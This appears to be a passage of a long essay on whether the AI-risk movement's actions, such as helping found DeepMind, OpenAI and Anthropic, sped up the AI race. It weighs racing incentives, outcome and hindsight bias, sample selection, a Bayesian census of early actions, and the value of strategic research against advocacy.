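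*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their principle. Much of what people now value came from someone who went ahead without general approval. This includes the AI-risk movement, since a vote among AI researchers in 2000 would hardly have favoured an institute to study the dangers of superintelligence. The principle is therefore more useful for actions that are hard to reverse, such as adding a competitor to a race, than for essays or research that others can ignore. It was also available before OpenAI's launch, as Bostrom and colleagues had circulated the argument two years earlier in a working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013).

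### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's decision in 2026 to give up its pledge to pause is unusual because the company openly named competition as a reason. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, the company would stop training an AI that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this trigger with more flexible responses. Anthropic (2026) said the change built on what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

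Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic also blamed governments. Firstpost quotes it as saying that policy had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussion of safety had not gained traction at the federal level.

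Anthropic's own statement appears to support the structural diagnosis. The company knew the danger well, since it had written a policy about it. A fully informed person who cared only about the risk might also accept its argument, at least in 2026, when several rivals were close behind. But a company that did not want to lose revenue would make the same argument, and outsiders cannot tell from the statement alone which motive was behind it.

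Anthropic made the pledge ten months after ChatGPT's release, when OpenAI and Google were already racing, so the presence of competitors cannot explain why it made sense in 2023 and not in 2026. Perhaps Anthropic had expected other companies and governments to follow its example, in which case it knew the dangers of AI but misjudged everyone else's incentives. Or perhaps promising to stop at a distant threshold required little sacrifice until the threshold came near. Anthropic's call in June 2026 for a coordinated pause is consistent with a willingness to stop if others did, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic gave up little by making it.

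Otherwise critical observers gave Anthropic some credit for candour. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thought it better to break a commitment officially than quietly later. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agreed that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

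People also disagree about whether the incentive structure leaves developers no choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which competitors race no matter how large the catastrophe is. Investors normally wait when a mistake could be costly, but waiting loses its value if the runner-up gets little. And if a rival would cause the same catastrophe by going first, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a competitor prefers to go first or second.

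*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the belief behind racing, which is that AI is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The paper argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest, because it raises several risks, the prize may be smaller than racers think, and one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

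The two papers differ on whether a rival would respond to restraint. If the rival would go just as fast anyway, the first paper is right and holding back achieves little. If the rival is hurrying partly because it fears the other side, slowing down also lowers the chance that the rival causes a catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe matters again. In that case, some of the racing that seems to come from incentives comes from missing knowledge, because racers who understood their own interests would slow down.

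### What each diagnosis recommends

Facts can help when the cause was ignorance. Someone deciding in 2017 whether to give OpenAI money or send it a gifted graduate would have benefited from a careful estimate of how much each would speed up AI, but nobody had made one. The case for strategic study is about mistakes like this, and it applies best to people whose income and status did not depend on the answer.

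Better information helps much less when the problem is incentives. Sutskever understood Alexander's argument within an hour, but the need to recruit outweighed it. People who know they will later want to go ahead can commit in advance not to, but this works only if someone else can hold them to it. Anthropic could rewrite its pledge because the pledge was its own. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Altman but still lost when the staff and Microsoft opposed it. To survive competition, a commitment probably needs a regulator, a court or a contract behind it, and a party that will lose something if the company breaks it.

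If the incentive structure was the cause, the remedy has to change what several parties do at once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust, and agreeing on common aims and on more precautions than each team would take alone. Sharing the prize would also help, because it makes losing less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies one way to share it, in which developers promise to give away part of any extreme profits. In the no-information version of the racing model with two teams and µ at 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. Real companies will not respond so neatly, and a promise to share profits would be as easy to drop as Anthropic's unless somebody could enforce it.

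Strategic research can still help with motives and structure if it studies them. Useful questions would include how to check that a rival has paused, who could enforce a pledge, and how a competitor reacts when another slows down. But researchers would need to be careful about what they publish. In the racing model with two teams and full enmity, showing both teams exactly how close they were would raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

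## Are the known cases a fair sample?

Most of the evidence that the AI-risk movement's actions backfire comes from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the same years, members of the movement also set up research institutes, ran conferences, paid for fellowships and advised governments, and critics seldom ask how those efforts turned out. Premise 5 requires the three companies to be a fair guide to what people worried about AI can expect when they act now. If people remember these companies because they became powerful and alarming, this selection effect will make acting look more dangerous than it usually is.

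### Famous results and forgotten ones

In 2010, the year DeepMind began, Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded another AI company, Vicarious. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Vicarious publicly expressed some concern about the risks of future AI, and its founders signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Google's parent company bought it in 2022. A study begun in 2010 of what happens when people with such worries start AI companies would have had to follow both firms, but the usual histories of the race include DeepMind and leave out Vicarious.

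Smaller projects are even easier to forget. In 2017 two members of the movement announced the AI Alignment Prize for publicly posted work on alignment, but they ended it after four rounds because fewer people were taking part. RAISE, which tried to build an online course on AI safety, closed in 2019. Neither project seems to have done any harm, and critics leave both out when they list what the movement has done.

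Fame also affects how much evidence there is. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) describes a three-week trial over a company valued at $852 billion, in which lawyers produced emails, diary entries and sometimes embarrassing text messages. Nobody is likely to search a small university institute's correspondence as thoroughly, so historians will find more signs of rivalry and muddled motives at OpenAI even if other organisations had just as many.

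Averted harms leave even less evidence. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the full version for fear of misuse. Connor Leahy, a programmer, built his own copy but decided not to release it after Buck Shlegeris of MIRI persuaded him that developers needed shared habits of restraint before somebody built something truly dangerous. OpenAI released the full model that November, so Leahy's decision could have prevented little harm by itself. But people know about it only because he wrote an essay explaining it. Somebody who considered founding a laboratory in 2015 and decided against it would have had no reason to tell anyone.

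The same applies to warnings. One reader of Landau-Taylor's essay wrote that they had avoided posting about AI and talked to people privately instead. The reader said this might not have achieved much, but at least it hadn't helped bring about OpenAI. Historians can study Bostrom's book and whom it inspired, but not the books and posts that cautious people never wrote.

### Judging a decision by its result

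Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician decided to do a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the man died, although the physician's choice and the odds were the same in both cases.

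Twenty students is a small sample, and each saw both versions of the story. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. The bias appeared even among the 44 participants who said results should not count, or probably should not. Their average rating was 1.71 after successes and 0.96 after failures.

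Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is an obvious case where outcome bias could distort judgment. Whether the grant was a mistake depends on the odds a careful donor could have estimated at the time. A reader who knows about ChatGPT will probably judge the reasoning behind the grant more harshly than if OpenAI had run out of money and closed in 2018, though the reasoning would have been the same.

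Results are still good evidence for some purposes. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is some reason to suspect bad thinking if the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Results can also teach people the odds in similar situations. Drawing cards from a deck with an unknown mix of colors helps people estimate the proportion of red cards, whereas drawing from an ordinary deck and replacing each card teaches them nothing about the odds, which they already know. Nobody knows how often actions by people worried about AI backfire, so each result should change the estimate a little, even if every decision was reasonable when it was made.

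### Seeing the result as foreseeable

People who know how something turned out also tend to think they could have predicted it, which is called hindsight bias. The classic experiments date from 1975 and are reprinted in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible endings. Twenty students who did not know the ending gave the British, on average, a 33.8% chance of winning. Another 20, whose passage also said that the British had won, gave them 57.2%.

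The effect did not depend on the added sentence being true. Students who read that the Gurkas had won put the chance of a Gurka victory at 38.4%, against 21.3% among students who were not told the outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, people who had read an ending rated it likelier than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence in the passage said that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a Hebrew-speaking class, students who thought the British had won rated its importance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11. Scott Alexander's essay of December 2015 may likewise look like an unmistakable warning because readers know what happened next. At the time, people following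 the argument could also read Hibbard's reply that secrecy was the greater danger.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's results, of which one succeeded and two failed. The successful one, in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of 0.12 after pooling all their comparisons. Both teams repeated a later Fischhoff experiment, in which people who knew the ending tried to answer as if they did not. Hindsight bias is very probably real, since it has a large literature beyond these tests, including work on medical diagnoses and labour disputes. But the jump from 34% to 57% is a poor guide to its usual size.

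In AI strategy, hindsight bias makes the early advocates look more foolish than they were. It also makes more study look like a surer remedy than it is, because a result that seems obvious now also seems like it was easy to discover. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) calls this a form of overconfidence, in which people underestimate how much they have to learn and a "seemingly surprise-free past" is followed by a future full of surprises.

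Predictions that critics wrote down beforehand are the best protection against hindsight bias. Alexander published his within a week of OpenAI's launch and Hoffman published his in 2017, so ChatGPT cannot have biased either of them. But people now quote these predictions because they seem to have been right, and forget the warnings that missed. In 2020, Andy Jones wondered on LessWrong whether GPT-3 would prompt projects a hundred times larger at Google and Facebook within months. No such project appeared in that time, and Google did not declare its "code red" until ChatGPT came out more than two years later. Measuring how foreseeable the race was would require collecting all the forecasts from those years, including the ones that were wrong about its timing.

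### Critics, rivals and insiders

Much of the history comes from people with a reason to tell it one way. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, by the philosopher Émile Torres, argues that no group has done more to speed up the race to AGI than the people who fear it. Torres thinks it plausible that there would be no race without them. Torres gives useful details, such as that Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, and that Hassabis then followed Thiel to his mansion and asked for money. Thiel gave him $1.85 million in all. But Torres does not consider what Google or Facebook would have done without DeepMind and OpenAI, and ends by urging governments to stop listening to the movement.

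Landau-Taylor tells a story similar to Torres's, although he wants AGI and Torres regards the race to build it as dangerous. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it might seem, because both use the same few companies and donors as examples, and neither listed the movement's actions and then counted how many went wrong.

Musk and OpenAI had more money at stake. Musk complained that OpenAI's leaders had taken his $38 million and then stolen a charity. Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports OpenAI's answer that he was suing to help his own AI company. iTnews' *OpenAI defeats Elon Musk's lawsuit* quotes an OpenAI lawyer calling the case a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

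Both sides' cases depended on OpenAI having begun with a noble promise, which Musk said Altman had broken and OpenAI said it was still keeping. Neither side therefore had any reason to argue that founding the company had been a mistake. Judge Gonzalez Rogers also made clear early on, according to the Los Angeles Times, that she did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers. As a result, the trial produced a great deal of evidence about money, control and honesty, but very little about whether OpenAI made a catastrophe more likely.

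AI companies benefit from appearing to have changed the world without endangering it, so they have a reason to exaggerate their influence and play down the harm.

Most of these accounts make the movement look more harmful, or at least more influential, than it was, while others make it look better. Christiano and Karnofsky assessed their own decisions, Coefficient Giving surveyed people whose training it had often paid for, and MIRI wrote about its own change of mind. These people know the events well, but they are judging themselves, their friends or their employers.

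Insiders sometimes criticize the movement. Schmied compiled his list of possible harms while believing that the movement had probably done good, and the founder of RAISE published an account of why it failed. Self-criticism can also be flattering, since claiming that a few hundred people on the internet started the AI race implies that they were extremely important.

Some harms may never have become public. Karnofsky's supporters say that a confidentiality agreement covers the improvements he won on OpenAI's board, but such agreements can also hide bad results. MIRI has kept most of its research private by default since 2018, so outsiders can't tell what harm this has prevented or whether the research has done any good. A safety researcher whose idea makes a commercial model cheaper to train may never be free to say so. OpenAI's early emails became public through Musk's lawsuit. If the founders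 had stayed on good terms, the public record of OpenAI's founding would consist mostly of announcements. Nobody has forced DeepMind or Anthropic to publish their early emails.

### Three laboratories and one race

The three laboratories also provide less evidence than three unrelated companies would. Altman proposed OpenAI so that someone other than Google, which owned DeepMind, would build AGI first. Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic, using what they had learned at OpenAI. OpenAI might not exist without DeepMind, and Anthropic would not exist in anything like its present form without OpenAI.

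The same backers also appear repeatedly. Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind in 2011 and put $25 million into Anthropic a decade later. Musk invested in DeepMind before he helped found its rival, OpenAI. Legg received a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence before he co-founded DeepMind. If these people shared a mistaken idea, it could have affected all three companies, so the three cases may not be independent.

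The harms attributed to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also overlap, so counting one backfire for each company partly counts the same race three times. Much of the case against DeepMind is that it provoked the founding of OpenAI, and much of the case against Anthropic's founders concerns GPT-3, which they built at OpenAI.

Still, it is about right to count them as something between one case and three. Musk was reacting to DeepMind and also to Google's purchase of it, which the movement did not cause. Anthropic's founders had watched OpenAI for years and could have concluded that the world did not need another laboratory. They made a new decision with more information, so it is fair to count the result at least partly as new evidence.

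### A census of early actions

A fairer test would list the movement's early actions first and ask afterwards how they turned out. Somebody who knows the results while choosing the list can get almost any rate of backfires, so the rules should come first. These would be reasonable:

- The people who started or funded the action had already said publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, or were acting with someone who had.
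- They began between 2005 and 2021, which allows about five years or more for results to appear.
- They started an organisation, held a conference for the whole field, or ran a programme of grants. It does not matter whether it lasted.
- Later support for an organisation counts as part of that organisation's case, so Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant belongs with the founding of OpenAI.
- An insider and a critic separately judge whether the action raised the risk of catastrophe, using the same standard of evidence for every entry, and may answer that they cannot tell.

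The first rule probably excludes Vicarious, whose founders signed the open letter five years after they started the company. Excluding it weakens the argument that AI companies founded by people worried about AI are harmless. Researchers should make this kind of decision before they look at results.

The *Timeline of AI safety* is a good place to start, because it is meant to list the launch of every AI safety organisation and most of Open Philanthropy's grants in the field. It omits some small grants and, for the years since 2000, includes only the more notable commentary, so it also slightly favours well-known cases. The table shows twelve entries that fit the rules, mostly from the *Timeline*, and a full list would be several times longer.

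| Year | Action | Kind | How it might have raised the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute | Institute | Bostrom's book from his time there impressed Altman |
| 2010 | Helping DeepMind find investors | AI company | It prompted bids from Google and Facebook |
| 2014 | AI Impacts | Research programme | Its forecasts could make AGI look like a good investment |
| 2015 | Puerto Rico meeting | Conference | It brought Musk together with leading researchers |
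| 2015 | Future of Life Institute's first grants, from Musk's $10 million | Grants | Safety research can improve products |
| 2015 | OpenAI | AI company | It gave DeepMind a rival and showed others how to scale |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Institute | It trains researchers whom AI companies may hire |
| 2017 | Asilomar meeting | Conference | Its agreed principles could make companies look more careful than they are |
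| 2017 | Governance of AI Program, Oxford | Policy research | It could convince governments that AI decides who wins |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | Policy work | Its studies of national security could encourage a race with China |
| 2021 | Alignment Research Center | Research and evaluation | Tests of dangerous abilities give developers a score to improve |
| 2021 | Anthropic | AI company | It added another leading developer |

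Every entry has a plausible route to harm, so having one isn't enough to call something a backfire. There is documentary evidence that the companies raced, and little evidence that most of the other entries did serious harm. But nobody has looked nearly as hard at those entries.

If a judge counts the Puerto Rico meeting as a backfire because it helped to start OpenAI, and also counts OpenAI, one chain of events is counted twice. The Future of Humanity Institute raises the same problem if its main fault was that Altman read Bostrom's book. A census would need to assign each harm to one entry or treat the linked entries as a single case.

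### How the count changes the estimate

Suppose, as an invented example, that before looking at any of these cases someone thinks an action of this kind has a 30% chance of backfiring. How far evidence should move that estimate depends on how firmly they hold it. A Beta distribution, which spreads probability over all the possible rates of backfire, expresses both the estimate and how firmly it is held. Beta(3,7) has an average of 30%, and someone who holds it behaves as if they had already seen ten cases, three of which backfired. They think there is about a two in three chance that the true rate lies between 16% and 44%.

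Each new backfire adds one to the first number, and each new case without a backfire adds one to the second. The new estimate is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so after n new cases, b of them backfires, it is (3 + b) / (10 + n). Someone more confident in the 30% could start from Beta(30,70), which has the same average but would change much less with each new case.

| How the cases count | Distribution | Estimated chance of a backfire | Range with about a two-in-three chance of holding the true rate |
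|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking at any | Beta(3,7) | 30% | 16–44% |
| Three backfires in three independent cases | Beta(6,7) | 46% | 33–59% |
| The three laboratories as one case | Beta(4,7) | 36% | 22–50% |
| Three backfires in a census of twelve | Beta(6,16) | 27% | 18–37% |

Counting only the three laboratories, as independent cases, raises the estimate by half, to 46%. Counting them as two cases gives 42%, and counting them as one removes most of the increase. If the other nine entries are included and none of them backfired, the estimate falls slightly below its starting point. If the laboratories also count as one case and the other nine as separate cases, there is one backfire in ten cases, and the estimate is 20%.

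The 46% figure also depends on the three cases having been chosen without regard to how they turned out. If a critic searches the movement's history and reports only the backfires, every case on the list will be a backfire whether the true rate is 5% or 50%. The list then gives almost no information about the rate unless the critic also says how many actions the search covered. Someone who learned about the laboratories this way should stay close to 30%.

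Hidden harms could push the estimate back up. If two of the nine quieter entries also backfired, the census would give 36%, and if four did, it would give 45%, almost the rate for the three laboratories alone. But counting all three laboratories as definite backfires favours the critics, because it is uncertain how much AI development sped up and how much harm that did.

Adding more small projects would also lower the rate. With 50 entries and only three backfires, the estimate would be 10%, but mainly because the list included many projects too small to do much harm or good. The rate also counts a failed online course the same as the founding of OpenAI, though one action in fifty might do more damage than the other forty-nine do good. Applying Habryka's rule that benefits should count as broadly as harms would require a census that also estimated the size of each effect.

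The three suspected backfires are all cases where the movement helped somebody start a company that builds advanced AI, and this pattern matters more to premise 5 than the average over all twelve entries. If none of the other nine backfired, the same Beta(3,7) prior gives an estimated backfire rate for them of 3 in 19, or about 16%. Those nine are not independent either, because Open Philanthropy funded at least six of them and the Future of Life Institute ran both of the conferences and the grant programme. A mistake in either organisation's thinking could have affected several at once. If the nine amount to only four separate cases, the estimate is 21%.

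The laboratory cases are thus a fairly good guide for someone deciding whether to found or fund another AI company, but a much poorer one for someone considering a research institute or a conference. The evidence on lobbying is thinner still, because the movement barely attempted legislation before 2023 and none of the twelve entries is a campaign for a law.

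## Can strategic study deliver the missing knowledge?

Altman wrote to Musk about a new AI laboratory on 25 May 2015, and OpenAI launched 200 days later. According to premise 4, strategic study could have told people in their position something useful in time, and they would have acted on it. The study most relevant to their plan, Bostrom's paper on openness, came out the year after the launch. Researchers can rarely answer a question within 200 days, so the work has to start before anyone knows who will need it. People who want more study are therefore mostly asking for a permanent field of research rather than a report before each big decision.

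### The case for studying first

Rozendal and colleagues made the fullest case for strategic study in 2019. They wrote for Convergence, an organisation founded to do this kind of research, so they had an interest in the conclusion. They add two kinds of supporting work to the levels of values, strategy and tactics. "Informing research" establishes facts, such as how soon human-level AI is likely to arrive, and "improvement research" develops better methods.

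They expect the value of research at each level to follow an S-curve. Progress is slow at first because the questions are vague and tangled together, and because there is little point in planning carefully for a goal one may soon drop. It speeds up as each good piece of work raises several clearer questions. It slows again once researchers have answered the big questions or found that they can't, after which extra effort is better spent one level down. Their rule of thumb is to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information", which in 2019 they took to be strategy.

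If the value of strategic study follows an S-curve, the simplest model is the logistic, in which each extra unit of effort adds kV(1 − V/L), where V is the value gained so far, L is the most the field can ever yield, and k sets the rate of growth. When researchers have gained 10% of L, the next unit of effort adds 0.09kL, the same as when they have gained 90%. Slow progress alone therefore doesn't show whether a field has barely started or is nearly exhausted, and much of the disagreement about strategic study is over which of these is true of it.

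Rozendal and colleagues also argue that study is safer than action. Campaigners who approach the wrong officials, or approach them badly, can make a government less likely to take the subject seriously, and that is hard to undo. Strategy research produces general advice, which is less likely to be wrong and leaves more chances to catch a mistake before anyone acts on it. But it is also less useful. For example, "avoid arms races" is nearly always right, but it would not have been enough for Open Philanthropy to decide whether to give OpenAI $30 million.

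### Carrick Flynn's advice to wait

In September 2017 Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, reported in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that the movement widely agreed it should not yet push for specific policies, apart from a few safe ones. Campaigners cannot easily pass the opposite of a law they have just won, and it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop one. He had heard thoughtful people tentatively suggest that openness and competition law might be bad for AI safety, and that invasive surveillance might be good for it. If such surprising claims could be true, ordinary political instincts were a poor guide to AI policy.

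Flynn listed only three policies that he thought were robustly good: funding safety research, committing to develop AI for the common good, and avoiding arms races. He was less sure of a fourth, joint research projects between governments. He thought other policies had to wait for disentanglement research, which turns vague, tangled questions into ones that other people can study. He gave Bostrom as the model for this work, but he thought the talent for it was rare and hard to spot in advance, and he said he had tried it himself and failed. This left the movement waiting for a few people. In the meantime, he advised everyone else to build careers in government and other influential places, and to be ready to act at short notice.

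The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed". It gives no reason, and a reader who asked three years later how the situation had changed got no visible reply. Flynn's 2022 run for Congress in Oregon fits his original advice to seek positions of influence. The label may apply to the idea of waiting or only to outdated career advice, so it is not good evidence that he changed his mind about waiting.

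One early reader, who claimed an inside view of Washington, had already given a reason to act early. If first moves are hard to reverse, other people's first moves are too, and those people may care less about safety. Waiting would then produce worse policy rather than no policy. The reader added that learning from mistakes does less harm when they are made early. This view has mostly held up. China had published its national AI plan two months before Flynn's post, and American officials came to talk of a race with little help from the movement.

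### Muehlhauser's and Daniel's doubts

Four years after Flynn, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, and that they agreed on very little. They could not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier, though there were also more veterans, and hence more views. Several people, himself included, had tried to clear things up through research, but he was not sure it had helped much.

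Premise 2 of the argument for more study concerns whether faster AI is worse. If specialists could not agree on this in 2021, a study in 2015 or 2017 would probably have given OpenAI's founders and donors only a list of considerations on each side. A narrower study, such as the missing estimate of how much a grant would speed OpenAI up, might have been more useful, at least to a donor who already believed that faster AI was worse, as Karnofsky later said he did.

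The research that Muehlhauser did find informative supports the same conclusion. It was mostly measurements of how AI improves with more computing power, forecasts of when powerful AI might arrive, and studies of the supply chain for advanced chips. Most of this is "informing research" in Rozendal and colleagues' scheme.

In 2019, Max Daniel commented to Rozendal and colleagues that research like theirs had already found nearly all the major considerations it reliably could. He argued that if more such work were very valuable, it should be easy to name valuable results from the previous five years at places like the Future of Humanity Institute. He preferred modest fact-finding, such as collecting better data on AI spending or interviewing American officials about how they understood AI.

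Kristoffersson, one of the three authors, was more hopeful. Daniel replied that they were in effect making different predictions, and that Kristoffersson could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years. Kristoffersson agreed to the test and added that foundational research may need time.

### What strategic study has produced since 2019

Convergence Analysis's own next step was a follow-up post that was more about method. It divided strategy research into mapping the possible actions and consequences, combining actions into strategies, modelling their effects, and choosing between them. One of its sample questions for the mapping stage is how efforts to reduce existential risk could backfire. The movement would have benefited from asking this in 2015, but the post does not try to answer it. When a reader asked what was new, one of the contributors replied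 that good frameworks often seem obvious once somebody has written them down. That is a fair defence of the framework, but it does not provide the results Daniel had asked for.

Other groups have done more. 80,000 Hours recommends this research as a career, calling it macrostrategy, so it has some interest in the research succeeding. In *Macrostrategy research*, it credits Carl Shulman and Bostrom with pioneering the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, a topic Anthropic now works on. It also credits the research with widening the range of dangers that people try to prevent to include, for example, the use of AI to engineer pandemics. It recommends *Gradual disempowerment*, in which the research group ACS describes people losing influence over society little by little, without any AI rebellion.

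This counts against Daniel, though less than it might seem. Christiano had sketched a similar slow loss of control in March 2019, three months before Daniel's comment. The moral status of AI is a large consideration, but it does not show how to lower the risk of catastrophe. It is hard to find a study since 2019 that has settled among specialists whether speeding up AI helps or harms, which is the question that matters most for the history of the laboratories.

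Decision-makers also had to act on the research. Vice President J.D. Vance said in a 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published that year. In September 2026 he was praising the administration for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Readers can accept a forecast without accepting its advice, and their incentives often determine which part they accept.

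The most likely case of study changing a major decision came from fact-finding. Muehlhauser valued the work on chip supply chains by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The center's founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the White House in 2021, and in October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The center's influence on the policy is inferred from the order of events and from who worked where, and officials had other reasons for the restrictions. It is also unclear whether the effect was good or bad. Muehlhauser later left these controls off a published list of policies he favoured because he saw both advantages and drawbacks in them.

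That list, which he posted on Open Philanthropy's website in April 2023, is the best evidence that the field had become clearer. By then he also sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares. He wrote that much had changed since 2021, and he named 12 US policies that he tentatively thought would reduce the risk, including licences for very large clusters of chips, safety tests by independent auditors and compulsory reporting of AI incidents. He warned that none of the 12 had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might do net harm, and that as far as he knew nobody had worked one out in enough detail to put it into effect.

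Muehlhauser did not say which findings had changed his mind, but he said that many people were asking him for ideas after recent advances in AI, so events may have influenced him as much as research did. Some of the policies have since partly become law, such as incident reporting under California's SB 53.

The uncertainty remains. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Nick Marsh calls near-term AI policy confusing, except for two recommendations. He says that some proposals look great at first but fail when one traces their effects through a detailed scenario. Most of the project's employees tentatively agree with him. Flynn had three or four safe recommendations in 2017, Muehlhauser had 12 tentative ones in 2023, and Marsh has two. They were answering somewhat different questions, so the numbers do not measure progress, but one would not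 expect them from a field in the steep part of its S-curve.

Strategic study has therefore done better than Daniel feared at identifying dangers and proposing policies, but not much better at showing whether a given action would raise or lower risk, which is the knowledge premise 4 requires. According to 80,000 Hours, probably only dozens of people work full-time on these questions about AI, so the field may still be at an early stage. Researchers also cannot check many of their conclusions, even with more staff, because the systems they write about do not exist yet.

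### Learning by taking part

Some critics think desk researchers are the wrong people to answer these questions. A commenter on Flynn's post, who had experience of the medical establishment, thought that ten clever effective altruists asked for a tidy set of hypotheses about how it works would produce nonsense that someone with years in the field could refute in minutes. Since AI strategy depends on how governments and companies behave, the commenter wanted people to learn by working in them, or alongside them on less important issues. Muehlhauser similarly advised most would-be strategists to study widely, talk to veterans, and get experience in a government or a leading AI laboratory before attempting strategy research.

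Rozendal and colleagues first wrote that interacting with the world has less net value when people are unsure of their strategy, because they might do damage. Daniel objected that a person can work in a government, or interview its staff, without recommending anything. Rozendal accepted this and said they should have written "affecting" or "changing" instead of "interacting". But he did not accept companies as evidence that strategy depends on experience and discussion. People trying to prevent a catastrophe have no signal like a company's profits to show whether their plan is working.

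The history of the laboratories supports both of them. OpenAI's founders learned in 2017, by running experiments, how much computing power mattered, and probably no one could have learned it from outside. But those experiments were part of the work that critics now regret. The fight over SB 1047 is a more encouraging example of learning by acting, because the governor's veto showed California's legislators what he would not sign, and they later passed SB 53.

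The movement could have learned a great deal about government at little risk, for example through jobs in legislators' offices. It would have learned less from such low-risk steps about the effect of founding a laboratory, which nobody can try out on a small scale and then undo.

### Researchers and advocates

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, makes the opposite complaint, that the movement studies too much. He made the case in a 2025 series of forum posts introduced by *An Activist View of AI Governance*. From websites and LinkedIn profiles, he counted the equivalent of about 202 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States and 56 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He left out his own staff of ten, who he expected would soon need other jobs because donors had turned the group down. Counting them as advocates would lower the ratio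 to about 3.1 to 1.

He thinks the ratio of researchers to advocates is backwards, because research in this field helps only by making advocates more effective, and many researchers can do only so much for one advocate. But a good study can help every advocate, including those who arrive years later. His stronger complaint is that most of the research is too abstract to help in politics. Muehlhauser admitted in 2023 that nobody had worked out the details of the policies he favoured, even though the movement had put research first for years.

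In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), Green-Lowe answers Muehlhauser directly. He thinks radical uncertainty is appropriate only when a field is so new that people are still defining its basic concepts, and that AI governance is past that stage. The policies he wants would require a company to check with somebody else before it releases a billion-dollar model. That could be an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or a safety researcher legally protected from dismissal. He sees developers' bad incentives as the remaining obstacle, and thinks overcoming them takes political effort more than further study.

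His argument is convincing for rules of this kind, since it is hard to see how a second opinion would make a dangerous release more likely. It does not extend to his claim that any of a wide range of regulations would be better than none, because people can still reasonably disagree about the effects of chip controls, a national AI project or a unilateral slowdown. He was also raising money for his own organisation. He accepts that "a certain amount of abstract research" was vital to building the field.

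Green-Lowe's readers argued about whether advocacy had already backfired. One said the movement had taken technical proposals to the Biden administration because it was in power, and that putting some of them into effect had been enough to turn Republicans, who had been fairly neutral, against the subject. Another doubted that the opposition was lasting, and pointed to Republican interest in protecting AI whistleblowers. Green-Lowe thought pushing for an executive order with one party's support had been careless, and that advocates should insist on sponsors from both. He went too far in calling bipartisan advocacy harmless, because an industry can spend money against a bill whoever sponsors it, but his advice about sponsors is a practical lesson learned from trying advocacy.

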